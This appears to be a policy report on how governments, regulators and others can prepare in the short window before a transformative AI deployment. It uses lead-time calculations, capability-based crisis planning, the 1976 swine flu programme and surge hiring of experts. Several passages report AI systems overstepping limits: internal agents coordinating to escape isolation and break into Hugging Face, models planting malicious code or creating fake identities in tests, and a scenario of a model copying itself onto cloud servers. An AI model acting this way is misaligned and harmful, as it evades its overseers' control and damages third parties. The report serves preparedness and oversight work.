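# What institutions can do in the last months before a transformative AI deployment

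## What a window of months looks like and who can act in it

A transformative deployment is the first wide use of an AI system that can change the economy, security or the pace of research on a large scale, whether that use is inside or outside its developer. The window is the time between a credible warning of such a deployment and the deployment itself. The events of 2026 suggest that institutions should expect a window of weeks to months, and that some will get no warning.

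A few companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models and are called frontier developers. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Frontier developers mostly keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access, so they can let their own staff use a model before releasing it to customers, or without ever releasing it.

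### Use inside the developer

Such use is internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish from development, because the system is already performing tasks, and from external deployment, because only the organisation that built the system has access. An example became public in August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of a "Model 2" for coding and generating data. The model appeared to be stronger than the company's best product, and Anthropic had no plans to release it.

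An internal model often has more freedom than the version customers get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and internal systems that can start training runs or call on other AI systems. An internal model can also harm outsiders without being released. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. About 1,200 of the company's internal agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were working on hacking tests, each meant to be isolated from the rest. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, then got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information.

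Internal deployment can matter as much as public release mainly because of its effect on AI research. Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, cite Anthropic's own figures. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month.

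As AI models improve, they do more of the research that produces better models. Whether this loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, which economists write as r. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows. At exactly 1 the pace holds steady, and above 1 it accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, drawn from the history of three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. At that pace, a three-month window would contain as much progress as two and a half years at today's rate.

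These estimates are based on limited data, and a shortage of computing power for experiments might stop the loop altogether. But the loop can start without a public release. Kwon and Casper therefore place internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment, because what a company does with its models today affects which products exist later, and when.

### How short the windows have been

In the case of OpenAI's model Astra, outsiders had about three weeks to prepare between the first news of its delay and the announcement that it would be released. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported the delay on 10 August. Within days it was also public that OpenAI had delayed the model because it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that on 1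 September the company announced it would soon release Astra broadly, but would at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Anthropic moved nearly as fast, launching Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and releasing updated versions by the start of September.

No developer stays ahead for long, either. The company with the highest score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has changed 12 times since March 2023, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index. That is a change every three to four months on average. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. In hacking ability, the gap was six to seven months in October. So even if one company holds back a dangerous capability, others may offer it within months, and anyone may be able to download it some time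 after that.

All of these comparisons cover models that outsiders can test, but the developers' unreleased models may be well ahead. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that both companies hold models "far more powerful" than their public ones and have struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Mills drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, including some over whether to reserve future models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The sources' anonymity is a reason for some caution, but part of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

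Anyone waiting for a launch date may therefore act too late. If the transformative use is internal, it may already have begun by the time the first outsider hears of the model.

### Why the warning may be late, private or disputed

The best-documented warning of 2026 had all three defects. It concerned models that Anthropic had in mid-July and assessed in an August risk report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then examined part of that report with access to a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of this disagreement sixteen weeks after mid-July, which is longer than many of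 the windows under discussion.

Much of the evidence stayed private. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it added that the speed-up might plausibly exceed that factor. METR published a companion study of the speed-up, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

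Even people with good access could therefore disagree about the size of the effect. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that this figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and fell to 1.4 when other companies' models were included. The tests are also becoming less useful. Anthropic said in August that its most concrete tests no longer detected gains in capability, which made it less confident in its assessment of Model 2. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the research abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure.

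Opinion about the pace of AI progress can change within a few months. In the spring of 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had concluded that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

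The date of a deployment is also uncertain because executives can change it. OpenAI postponed Astra and then cleared it within weeks. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and some employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety. A warning that gives a firm date is therefore less useful than it looks.

### Who can act alone

In a window of weeks, the most useful thing to know about an institution is what it can decide without anyone else's agreement.

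| Actor | Can decide alone | Needs others for |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Whether to train a model, use it internally, delay it or release it, and to whom | Restraint by rivals |
| Government testing body | What to look for in the models it can reach, and what to report | Access to unreleased models |
| Regulator | Demands and penalties that existing law allows | New powers, and often the knowledge that a system exists |
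| Security agency | What it buys and whom it warns | Control over what other customers and suppliers do |
| Legislature | New duties, powers and budgets | Technical information, and usually a good deal of time |
| Funder | Whom to pay, and how quickly | Access to models and any legal authority |
| Outside evaluator | What it concludes, and whether to take part | Access, and permission to publish confidential evidence |

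Developers have by far the most freedom. OpenAI slowed Astra in response to its own finding, and Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security work. Neither company can bind its competitors. Amodei noted in September that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Amodei and his critics also disagree about how far to slow down. He opposes a pause, while critics such as Lifland want one (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

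Testing bodies can publish what they find. Axios reported that the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to plant malicious code in an open-source project. Such a finding can lead a company to change its plans, but it does not by itself stop or delay a deployment.

What a regulator can do depends on existing laws, most of which were written for public products. Kwon and Casper compared four frameworks as they stood in January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover internal use. They require quarterly summaries of it, and reports of serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither gives the state the underlying test data or an independent way to check what a company reports, and a whole window could open and close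 between quarterly summaries. The EU's rules can also cover internal systems, but the company decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. A US federal bill would have allowed enforcement only after external release. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes an August 2026 White House plan to vet frontier models before their wide release. A model that a company never meant to release might still escape such vetting.

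Security agencies can move faster because they are large customers. In early 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). An agency can drop a supplier quickly, but the capability it objected to, or wanted, will probably still be on the market. Legislatures can change the powers of every other actor in the table, but Amodei estimates in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act.

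Funders and outside evaluators depend on each other. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. A donor can pay for more evaluators, but only a developer or a law can give them access. One answer is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

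### Whether the forecasts are good enough to act on

Someone could accept all of this and still think it a mistake to mobilise. Forecasts of transformative effects have wide margins, and METR's range was 1.1 to 2.9 even for a quantity that researchers were measuring at the time. Chan and colleagues concede that AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general. Even a generally superhuman system might not speed up technology much, since experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. Acting early also has drawbacks. Amodei held a version of this view about the AI of 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take and a law written in advance could have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers.

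Some preparation costs so little compared with what it could save that the forecast hardly matters. If a preparation costs c and would save B if a transformative deployment arrives soon, it is worth doing when the probability of that arrival is greater than c divided by B. A draft contract or a rehearsed chain of decisions might cost a hundredth of what it would save, which makes it worth doing at any probability above 1%, whether the forecast is 5% or 60%. Actions that help in most plausible futures and do little harm if the warning proves wrong are called no-regret actions. Chan and colleagues add that legal and physical safeguards can take years to build, so institutions have to prepare them beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in.

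This reply seems right for cheap measures, but it does not cover expensive ones. If stopping a product costs half of what it might save, the same calculation requires a probability above 50%, and the decision then depends on the quality of the forecast. Cheap measures may also not be enough. Amodei for years favoured steps that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws and data collection, but now says that they are insufficient.

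Past emergencies are better evidence than forecasts of what institutions can do at speed. In the Covid-19 response, the 2009 stress tests of American banks and the 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, officials had to decide before they had the information they wanted. A review of each case should cover what worked, what people improvised and what somebody had prepared years before. The preparation is easy to overlook. METR's study of Anthropic took about 11 weeks, but METR had already spent years evaluating models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, so a competent team without that experience might not be able to do the same in a window of months.

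## Choosing actions that can finish in time

An action that would help a great deal before a deployment may be nearly worthless a week after it. Anyone who learns that a deployment is coming therefore needs to know the lead time of each action they might take, from noticing the need to having the effect. Besides the work itself, this includes the weeks spent agreeing to the action, finding the legal power for it and hiring people to do it, which are easy to forget.

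### Counting backwards from the deployment

A small team can make a first estimate in an afternoon. They list the candidate actions and split the lead time of each into five parts: noticing, deciding, getting authority, staffing and carrying out the action. Then they work backwards from the expected deployment date to find the last day each part can begin. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) recommended a similar exercise in *The Swine Flu Affair*, their study of the US vaccination programme of 1976. They wanted officials to do it before a decision, when the answer could still change the choice, as well as after.

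The deployment date is uncertain, so an action may not finish in time. Suppose deployment is equally likely on any day from 30 to 120 days after the first warning. An action with a lead time of L days, where L is between 30 and 120, then finishes in time with probability (120 − L) / 90. An action that needs 60 days has a probability of 0.67, and one that needs 100 days has a probability of 0.22. Actions that take 30 days or less are certain to finish in time, and those that take 120 days or more are certain not to. The team can rank actions by expected value, which is the probability of finishing in time multiplied by the action's value. The numbers here are illustrative, and the values are points on an arbitrary scale.

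| Action | Notice | Decide | Get authority | Staff | Carry out | Total days | Chance in time | Value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a lead official and agree a contact list | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Have outsiders test the model | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 0.67 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Repair the most exposed public systems | 5 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 20 | 100 | 0.22 | 10 | 2.2 |
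| Pass a new statute | 5 | 40 | 150 | 20 | 30 | 245 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Repair the same systems, with authority and contracts already in place | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 1 | 10 | 10.0 |

Ranked by value alone, the statute would come first and the contact list last. When the ranking also accounts for time, the test comes first, the contact list second, and the statute drops out. Preparation moves the repairs from third place to first, as the last row shows. They still take 20 days, but somebody has already signed the contracts and settled who may order the work.

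For lead times between 30 and 120 days, each day that preparation removes adds one ninetieth of the action's full value, and each week's delay in starting loses about 8% of it. Saving a day of paperwork helps as much as saving a day of engineering, and is often easier. Shortening the statute's lead time gains nothing until the total falls below 120 days. Noticing a problem can by itself use up most of the window. METR's disagreement with Anthropic took sixteen weeks to become public, and in this example even an instant response after that long would have less than a one in ten chance of being in time.

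To have a 90% chance of finishing before the deployment, an action has to be done by day 39, and very few actions that start from nothing can meet that date. Planning to finish by the average deployment date, day 75, gives only a 50% chance of finishing in time. Even to meet that later date, a 60-day action has to start by day 15, and the unprepared repairs would have had to start 25 days before the warning.

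Several actions may also need the same people. Suppose one team must do two jobs in turn, one taking 60 days and worth 10 points, the other taking 30 days and worth 7. Starting with the longer job gives an expected 9.0 points, and starting with the shorter one gives 10.3. As long as both finishing dates fall within the range of possible deployment dates, the team should start with the job that has the most value per day of work, even if the other job is worth more.

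This method treats late work as worthless, which is often wrong. If the unprepared repairs keep half their value when they finish after the deployment, their expected value rises from 2.2 to 6.1. That puts them ahead of the outside test, which has little use after the release because it is meant to inform the release decision. Actions that stay useful after deployment deserve extra weight where a developer may already be using the system internally.

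### Listing candidates without a forecast

The arithmetic ranks the actions on a list but does not help officials decide which actions to include. They usually begin with the risk they think most likely and prepare for that. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends contingency plans for a range of scenarios, but officials still have to choose the scenarios.

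*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose actions that does not depend on how likely each crisis is. The method, capability-based planning, comes from defence and homeland security. Planners imagine many crises, work out what a government would have to be able to do in each, and give priority to the abilities that recur. The paper's example of the opposite approach is Britain's preparation for pandemics. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which was characteristic of Covid-19.

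The scenarios fall into four threat classes. For each class, the team chose three questions with two possible answers each, which gives eight combinations. They then looked for a scenario to fit each combination and, where several fitted, took the most severe.

| Threat class | First question | Second question | Third question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of AI | Do few or many hold the capability? | Is the harm tangible or intangible? | Has AI been improving itself repeatedly? |
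| Concentration of power | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Does the actor have authority to use AI this way? | Does AI act alone or does a human approve? |
| AI and biology | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Does the actor have authority to use AI this way? | Do few or many hold the capability? |
| AI and hacking | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Do few or many hold the capability? | Does AI act alone or does a human approve? |

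The grid is meant to counter the kind of bias that affected the US government's national list of capabilities in the 2000s. Twelve of the government's 15 planning scenarios involved terrorism, and the list also emphasized terrorism. A grid cannot remove bias, because somebody still chooses the questions, but it lets others see which questions were chosen.

Mengesha and colleagues define a capability as a function applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to "deployment", which means being able to cut off an AI system that is already in use. Raters judge each capability in each scenario by three yes-or-no gates and two three-point scales:

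- *Applicable*: the scenario creates a need for the capability.
- *Deployable*: a generally competent government could put it to use within the scenario's timescale without specific preparation.
- *Necessary*: no realistic substitute exists, and the response fails without it.
- *Effectiveness* runs from 1, an outcome no different from doing nothing, to 3, a change in the course of the crisis.
- *Side effects* run from 1, operating costs only, to 3, harm that lasts for years or falls on people whom the danger hardly threatened.

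In one of the paper's scenarios, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud servers. A rater considering containment would ask whether there is something to cut off, how much the cut-off would change the outcome, whether another measure would work instead, how the cut-off would affect the servers' other customers, and whether officials could arrange it in time. The last question is the deployable gate, a coarse version of the lead-time calculation. A capability that fails this gate has to be prepared in advance.

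Under the paper's no-regret rule, a capability earns a point for each scenario in which it applies and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for side effects. Its rank depends on the share of scenarios in which it earns a point. A government with different priorities can apply another rule to the same ratings, such as counting only the scenarios in which a capability is decisive, or only those in which it has no substitute.

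This rule is looser than the usual definition of a no-regret action, which must also do little harm if the warning proves wrong. Every scenario in the library is a crisis, so the ratings cannot show how much harm an action would do if no crisis came. A planner has to estimate that separately.

### What the pilot found

The team had time to rate 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice, against just under 30 scenarios. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, which are both forms of coordination, came first under nearly every ranking rule. If a fuller study found the same, governments could start on coordination without first agreeing how likely each danger is.

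When the team counted only scenarios in which a capability was decisive, the score for mobilising institutions fell to 0.04, while the score for containing a deployed system rose to 0.32, the highest of any capability. Mobilising institutions seems to rank first in the broader count because almost every crisis calls for some of it, although it rarely settles the outcome by itself. A government that relied on the broader ranking could end up well coordinated but with no means of shutting down a deployed system.

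In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable at once. This matters because the arithmetic above values actions one at a time. If a response needs twelve capabilities, and each independently has a 90% chance of being ready, there is only a 28% chance that all twelve will be ready. Finishing the eleventh may achieve little until somebody finishes the twelfth, so a planner should value the set as a whole. The biology scenarios had far fewer indispensable capabilities, so partial preparation is worth more there.

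The raters also thought that an unprepared government could generally manage only one of the 13 capabilities in time. The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was smaller for biology (38%) and hacking (36%), where existing agencies can take on some of the work.

None of these figures should carry much weight. Four-fifths of the capabilities have no rating, and the people who designed the method supplied the ratings, often for actions that no state has tried. Mengesha and colleagues call the results illustrative and the ranking tentative. They also assume a generally competent government, so a particular country could be better or worse placed. The pilot shows that a small team can fill in part of such a grid over a summer, and it offers some hypotheses, but it is not enough evidence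 for a minister to conclude that coordination deserves the next million pounds.

Two of its recommendations are worth following anyway. One is to name a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and the other is to check which people in the laboratories, suppliers and allied regulators would answer a call. Both take days and waste little if no crisis comes, so they meet the stricter meaning of no-regret as well. They also belong in any national AI crisis plan.

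The method does not specify when to act on a warning or when to stop. The American swine flu programme of 1976 shows how much trouble that omission can cause.

### A false alarm in 1976

In January 1976, influenza broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, and one of them died. On 12 February, the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified the virus in four of the cases, including the fatal one, as swine flu, a relative of the virus that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught it. Investigators found no spread between people outside Fort Dix.

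On 13 March David Sencer, the CDC's director, finished a memo proposing that the government buy vaccine for the whole population and immunise 213 million people in three months. Sencer called the situation "go or no go". On 24 March President Ford announced the programme on television, and by mid-April Congress had provided $135 million.

Neustadt and Fineberg's chronology shows how long each step took. Noticing took about four weeks and deciding about six. The first shots came on 1 October, 191 days after Ford's announcement. Ford did not sign a law on who would pay if the vaccine injured people until day 141. By early August the manufacturers had about 125 million doses in bulk, but their insurers had refused to cover them, and they would not package the doses without liability protection. Ahart (1977), in *The Swine Flu Program*, testified for the General Accounting Office, which audits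 the government for Congress, that the liability dispute was the main reason the first deliveries slipped from July to October. Even in October, there was enough vaccine for only about 12% of the population.

People inside the government had foreseen the insurance problem. In January, before the outbreak, the CDC had proposed legislation to compensate people injured by vaccines. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that the proposal came back with a handwritten note saying "This is not a problem." On 12 April, the head of an insurance association raised the matter with the White House budget director at the end of a meeting. The CDC did not finish its chart of the programme's steps until 27 April, a month after Ford had committed the country to the programme. The administration asked Congress for a law in June, and Congress passed one in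 August, after a cluster of deaths in Pennsylvania that officials briefly thought might be swine flu. If officials had spent a day in March working backwards from the first injection, they would probably have put insurance at the top of their list.

The pandemic never came. On 16 December, after more than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, officials suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal paralysis. Neustadt and Fineberg give the risk of the syndrome as about 1 in 105,000 vaccinated people and the risk of death as 1 in 2 million, which implies roughly 400 cases and 20 deaths. The Institute of Medicine's Immunization Safety Review committee later concluded that the evidence favoured a causal link between the vaccine and the syndrome in adults.

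By September 1977 people had also filed claims for more than $1.5 billion, Ahart reported, and a CDC official blamed a rise in measles on the diversion of staff to swine flu. The effect on public trust is harder to judge. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* describes lasting damage to confidence, while Neustadt and Fineberg, writing soon afterwards, thought the effect on the general public had been small.

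### Why nobody could change course

A false alarm does not prove that the decision was wrong. Most of the advisers who met on 10 March privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, and the precaution could still be worth taking at those odds. Their mistake was not sharing these estimates. Officials told their superiors that the probability was "unknown", and when Ford asked in July whether anything had changed, the assistant secretary for health said that it had not. By then most specialists thought that the danger was shrinking every week, but officials had never been given an estimate that they could revise.

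One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked in March at what point the government would stop preparing to immunise everyone and store the vaccine instead. The meeting ended without an answer. There was a serious case against storage, because immunity takes two weeks to develop, and in that time influenza can cross a city and spread further by air travel. Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist at the meeting, still defended immediate vaccination thirty years later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak, though that might well have been too slow. But this disagreement was about where to set the trigger for vaccination, and it did not justify having no trigger.

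Whether to vaccinate also depends on the alternative. Suppose mass vaccination would save 50,000 lives if a pandemic came and kill 20 people whether or not one came. Compared with doing nothing, it is worth doing if the chance of a pandemic is above 1 in 2,500. But if storing the vaccine and keeping clinics ready could save 45,000 of those lives, vaccinating at once would save only 5,000 more, and the threshold would rise to 1 in 250. The odds in March were well above both thresholds, which supports Sencer. By December, after ten months with almost no cases, they may no longer have been, and paralysis, lost trust and neglected measles would all push the threshold higher. Officials needed to repeat this comparison as the evidence came in.

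Sencer and Donald Millar, who ran the programme, still believed it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. But they conceded that the decision to begin immunising was open to serious debate, and that making the programme a presidential initiative had made it harder to change or stop.

### Which commitments to keep reversible

Sencer's memo combined two decisions that had different deadlines. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs, and they had just finished the year's production. If they slaughtered their roosters as usual, they could not start again for several months, so the decision to manufacture was urgent. The worst result of manufacturing needlessly was wasted money. Injecting the vaccine had no such deadline and could not be undone. In the chapter *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the government should have separated the two decisions.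 It could have ordered the vaccine in March and made mass vaccination depend on an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a stated size.

The same separation works for an AI deployment. Institutions can commit early to slow steps that they can cancel, such as retaining a test team, drafting an order, reserving computing time or signing an access agreement. They can also make at-risk investments early, which means paying for supplies before knowing whether they will be useful, as long as they could lose only money. Measures that restrict other people, such as a delay or a temporary limit on access, should lapse on a fixed date unless someone renews them for stated reasons. Institutions should wait longest before taking steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing the details of an unrepaired software flaw or publishing a model's weights, which anyone may have copied by the next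 day. A head of government can withdraw a public promise, but Ford's shows how hard that can be.

Waiting can also be irreversible. The roosters would have been gone by April, and a test team nobody has retained may have taken other work by the time the evidence is clear.

A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to finish the remaining steps. If a test result arrives on day 20 and deployment could come on day 30, those steps have to fit into ten days. If they can't, the institution has to shorten them, choose an earlier trigger or commit without one. The trigger should also be easy to observe without a long argument, such as a break-in by an AI agent or the start of internal use for research. A capability threshold is a poor trigger when the developer and its evaluator cannot agree whether a model has crossed it.

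Ahart told Congress that the health department should schedule formal re-evaluations whenever it has to make a decision based on very little scientific evidence. Neustadt and Fineberg thought scheduled reviews alone would not be enough, since officials had in effect reviewed the programme in June and July and carried on. They wanted a public list of the assumptions behind each decision. The 1976 list would have included one dose per person, three months to vaccinate everyone and no need for a liability law. All three were in doubt by the end of June. For an AI deployment, the list might include the expected date, the access the developer has promised and the number of people available. Officials should write beside each assumption what evidence would change their course and what they would do instead.

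## Assembling people and suppliers quickly

A government that needs technical experts within weeks can rarely get them by ordinary hiring. US federal agencies took an average of 98.3 days to fill a post in fiscal 2018, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Rapid Reinforcements* (2020). According to rebuilding.tech's *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent*, critical technical posts often take six to nine months to fill, while technology companies can hire skilled workers in weeks. In the earlier example of a deployment 30 to 120 days after the warning, an expert who arrives on day 98 has about a one in four chance of arriving before the deployment, with all the work still to do.

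The alternative is surge capacity, which means people and contracts arranged in advance so that an institution can call on them within days. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) is a detailed study of what the US government could do in an AI emergency. It found that the government's own teams are small and overstretched, and that most of the people it would need are at AI companies, universities and nonprofits.

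### Hiring routes and the time they take

The Institute picked out three ways of bringing in outsiders without the usual competition for a post, and added contracting as a fourth.

| Route | Whom it can bring in | Usual time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | Three to six months, sometimes a year | Excludes companies and independent researchers |
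| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone, including company staff | Potentially short, but internal reviews can slow it | Cannot do the work of the agency's regular employees |
| "Schedule A" appointment for a critical hiring need | Almost anyone | Weeks or months | Lasts 30 days, renewable once, and the government pays the whole salary |
| Order under a standby contract | The contractor's staff | Short if the contract exists, long if it does not | Covers only the skills the contractor has |

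Even the three quicker hiring routes have historically taken three to six months on average. Much of the delay in a secondment comes from the agreement between the agency and the lender. They have to settle who pays, and lawyers on both sides have to approve the text. If an agency approaches many lenders at once, its own legal review can take two weeks or more. An agency also has to certify that a nonprofit is eligible, which it can do only while processing a particular person. But the certification is permanent, and other agencies can generally rely on it. An agency could therefore bring in one person from each likely lender now, on any useful project, to make later secondments from those lenders faster.

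Low government pay is less of an obstacle than it looks. Pay for an expert appointment was capped at about $163,000 a year in 2025, far below what AI companies offer. But an expert can waive government pay and keep an outside salary, and a university can keep paying someone it has seconded. Many employers might agree to this for a few weeks' work.

A Secret security clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence takes from six months to more than a year. The Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (January 2026) still called for reforms to reduce the burden of long waits. Much of this work would need clearances that only US citizens can get, and non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American institutions awarded in 2022. Rules on past drug use exclude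 or deter other candidates. Agencies can save some time by granting interim clearances and accepting each other's clearance decisions. They can also divide the work so that people without a clearance can start on the unclassified part.

Hiring can also be slow because managers often lack the technical knowledge to tell a good candidate from a poor one, and because several agencies may pursue the same few people without knowing it. A single shared list of experts, with their clearances and employers, would help with both problems.

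### Reserves and standby contracts

All of these routes work better if the agency does the paperwork before a crisis. Secondments, expert appointments and most Schedule A appointments allow intermittent work, so an agency can appoint and clear people in a quiet month and call them up when needed. It can also arrange help from companies in advance by adding a crisis clause to existing contracts or paying experts a retainer. The Institute's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve corps, whose members would be cleared in advance, train together and have job protection similar to military reservists'.

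Part of this became official policy in June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the government's personnel office 120 days, until early October, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of outside experts. The office could meet that deadline without having any reservists. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* points out that the reserve also has no appropriation and no statute establishing it, so the next administration could drop it.

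The Biden administration's experience suggests that recruitment takes months even with a president's backing. Biden ordered an AI "talent surge" in October 2023, and by late July 2024 agencies had hired more than 200 technologists, according to a White House fact sheet that Government Executive (2024) reported. That was a respectable result for nine months, but most windows before a deployment would be much shorter.

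Even with agreements in place, some reservists may not come, because a lender can end a secondment at any time and a university or research group will want its own experts at home during an AI emergency. Planners should therefore recruit more reservists than they need. If each has a 60% chance of answering the call, a team of 12 needs a list of at least 20, and preferably more, because people from the same organisation are likely to drop out together. A drill would give a better estimate of turnout than a guess. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, proposed regular drills of this kind, along with a government unit for AI emergencies and a hotline staffed by people who could recognise one.

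### Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce

Britain is the best example of a government assembling AI experts quickly. In April 2023 it announced a body of AI experts with £100 million of funding, Computer Weekly reported, and on 1 and 2 November it held an international AI summit at Bletchley Park.

| Date | What was in place |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | The money, and one frontier AI researcher, who had just joined the department |
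| June 2023 | A chair, Ian Hogarth, and still one researcher |
| 7 September 2023 | A small research team, a director, an advisory board, the first outside partners and a promise of access from AI companies |
| 30 October 2023 | A research team three times as large, 11 partners and research ready to show at the summit |
| May 2024 | More than 30 technical researchers |

The September entry comes from the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which Hogarth wrote after 11 weeks' work. The lone researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had interrupted a doctorate to join the government. By September the team included people who had worked at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several safety research groups. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, was to become research director while keeping a university post. The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit,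 were joining on secondment. The advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

As chair, Hogarth had unusual access, reporting jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, but few unusual powers. The department's top civil servant remained accountable for the money, the Treasury applied its normal spending controls, and appointments followed the normal rules on conflicts of interest. The speed seems to have come mainly from the prime minister's support and the choice of staff. Downing Street released a senior official, Ollie Ilott, to be the director. Ilott had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic and knew how to get things done in Whitehall.

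The taskforce improvised its own team, but it also saved time by using its partners' expertise, much of which had taken years to build. ARC Evals, now called METR, had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before their release. Trail of Bits, a security firm, had experience protecting heavily targeted organisations.

Hogarth's measure of progress slightly overstates the result, because adding up years of experience makes a small team sound large. In September the chair reported more than 50 years of combined experience at the frontier of AI, up from three, and the second progress report (Hogarth, 2023) put the figure at 150. Showing research at a summit is also easier than judging, against a deadline, whether a company should release a model. The number of researchers may be a fairer measure. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* counted 30 about a year after Hogarth arrived,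 when the renamed body was still building its capacity to test models.

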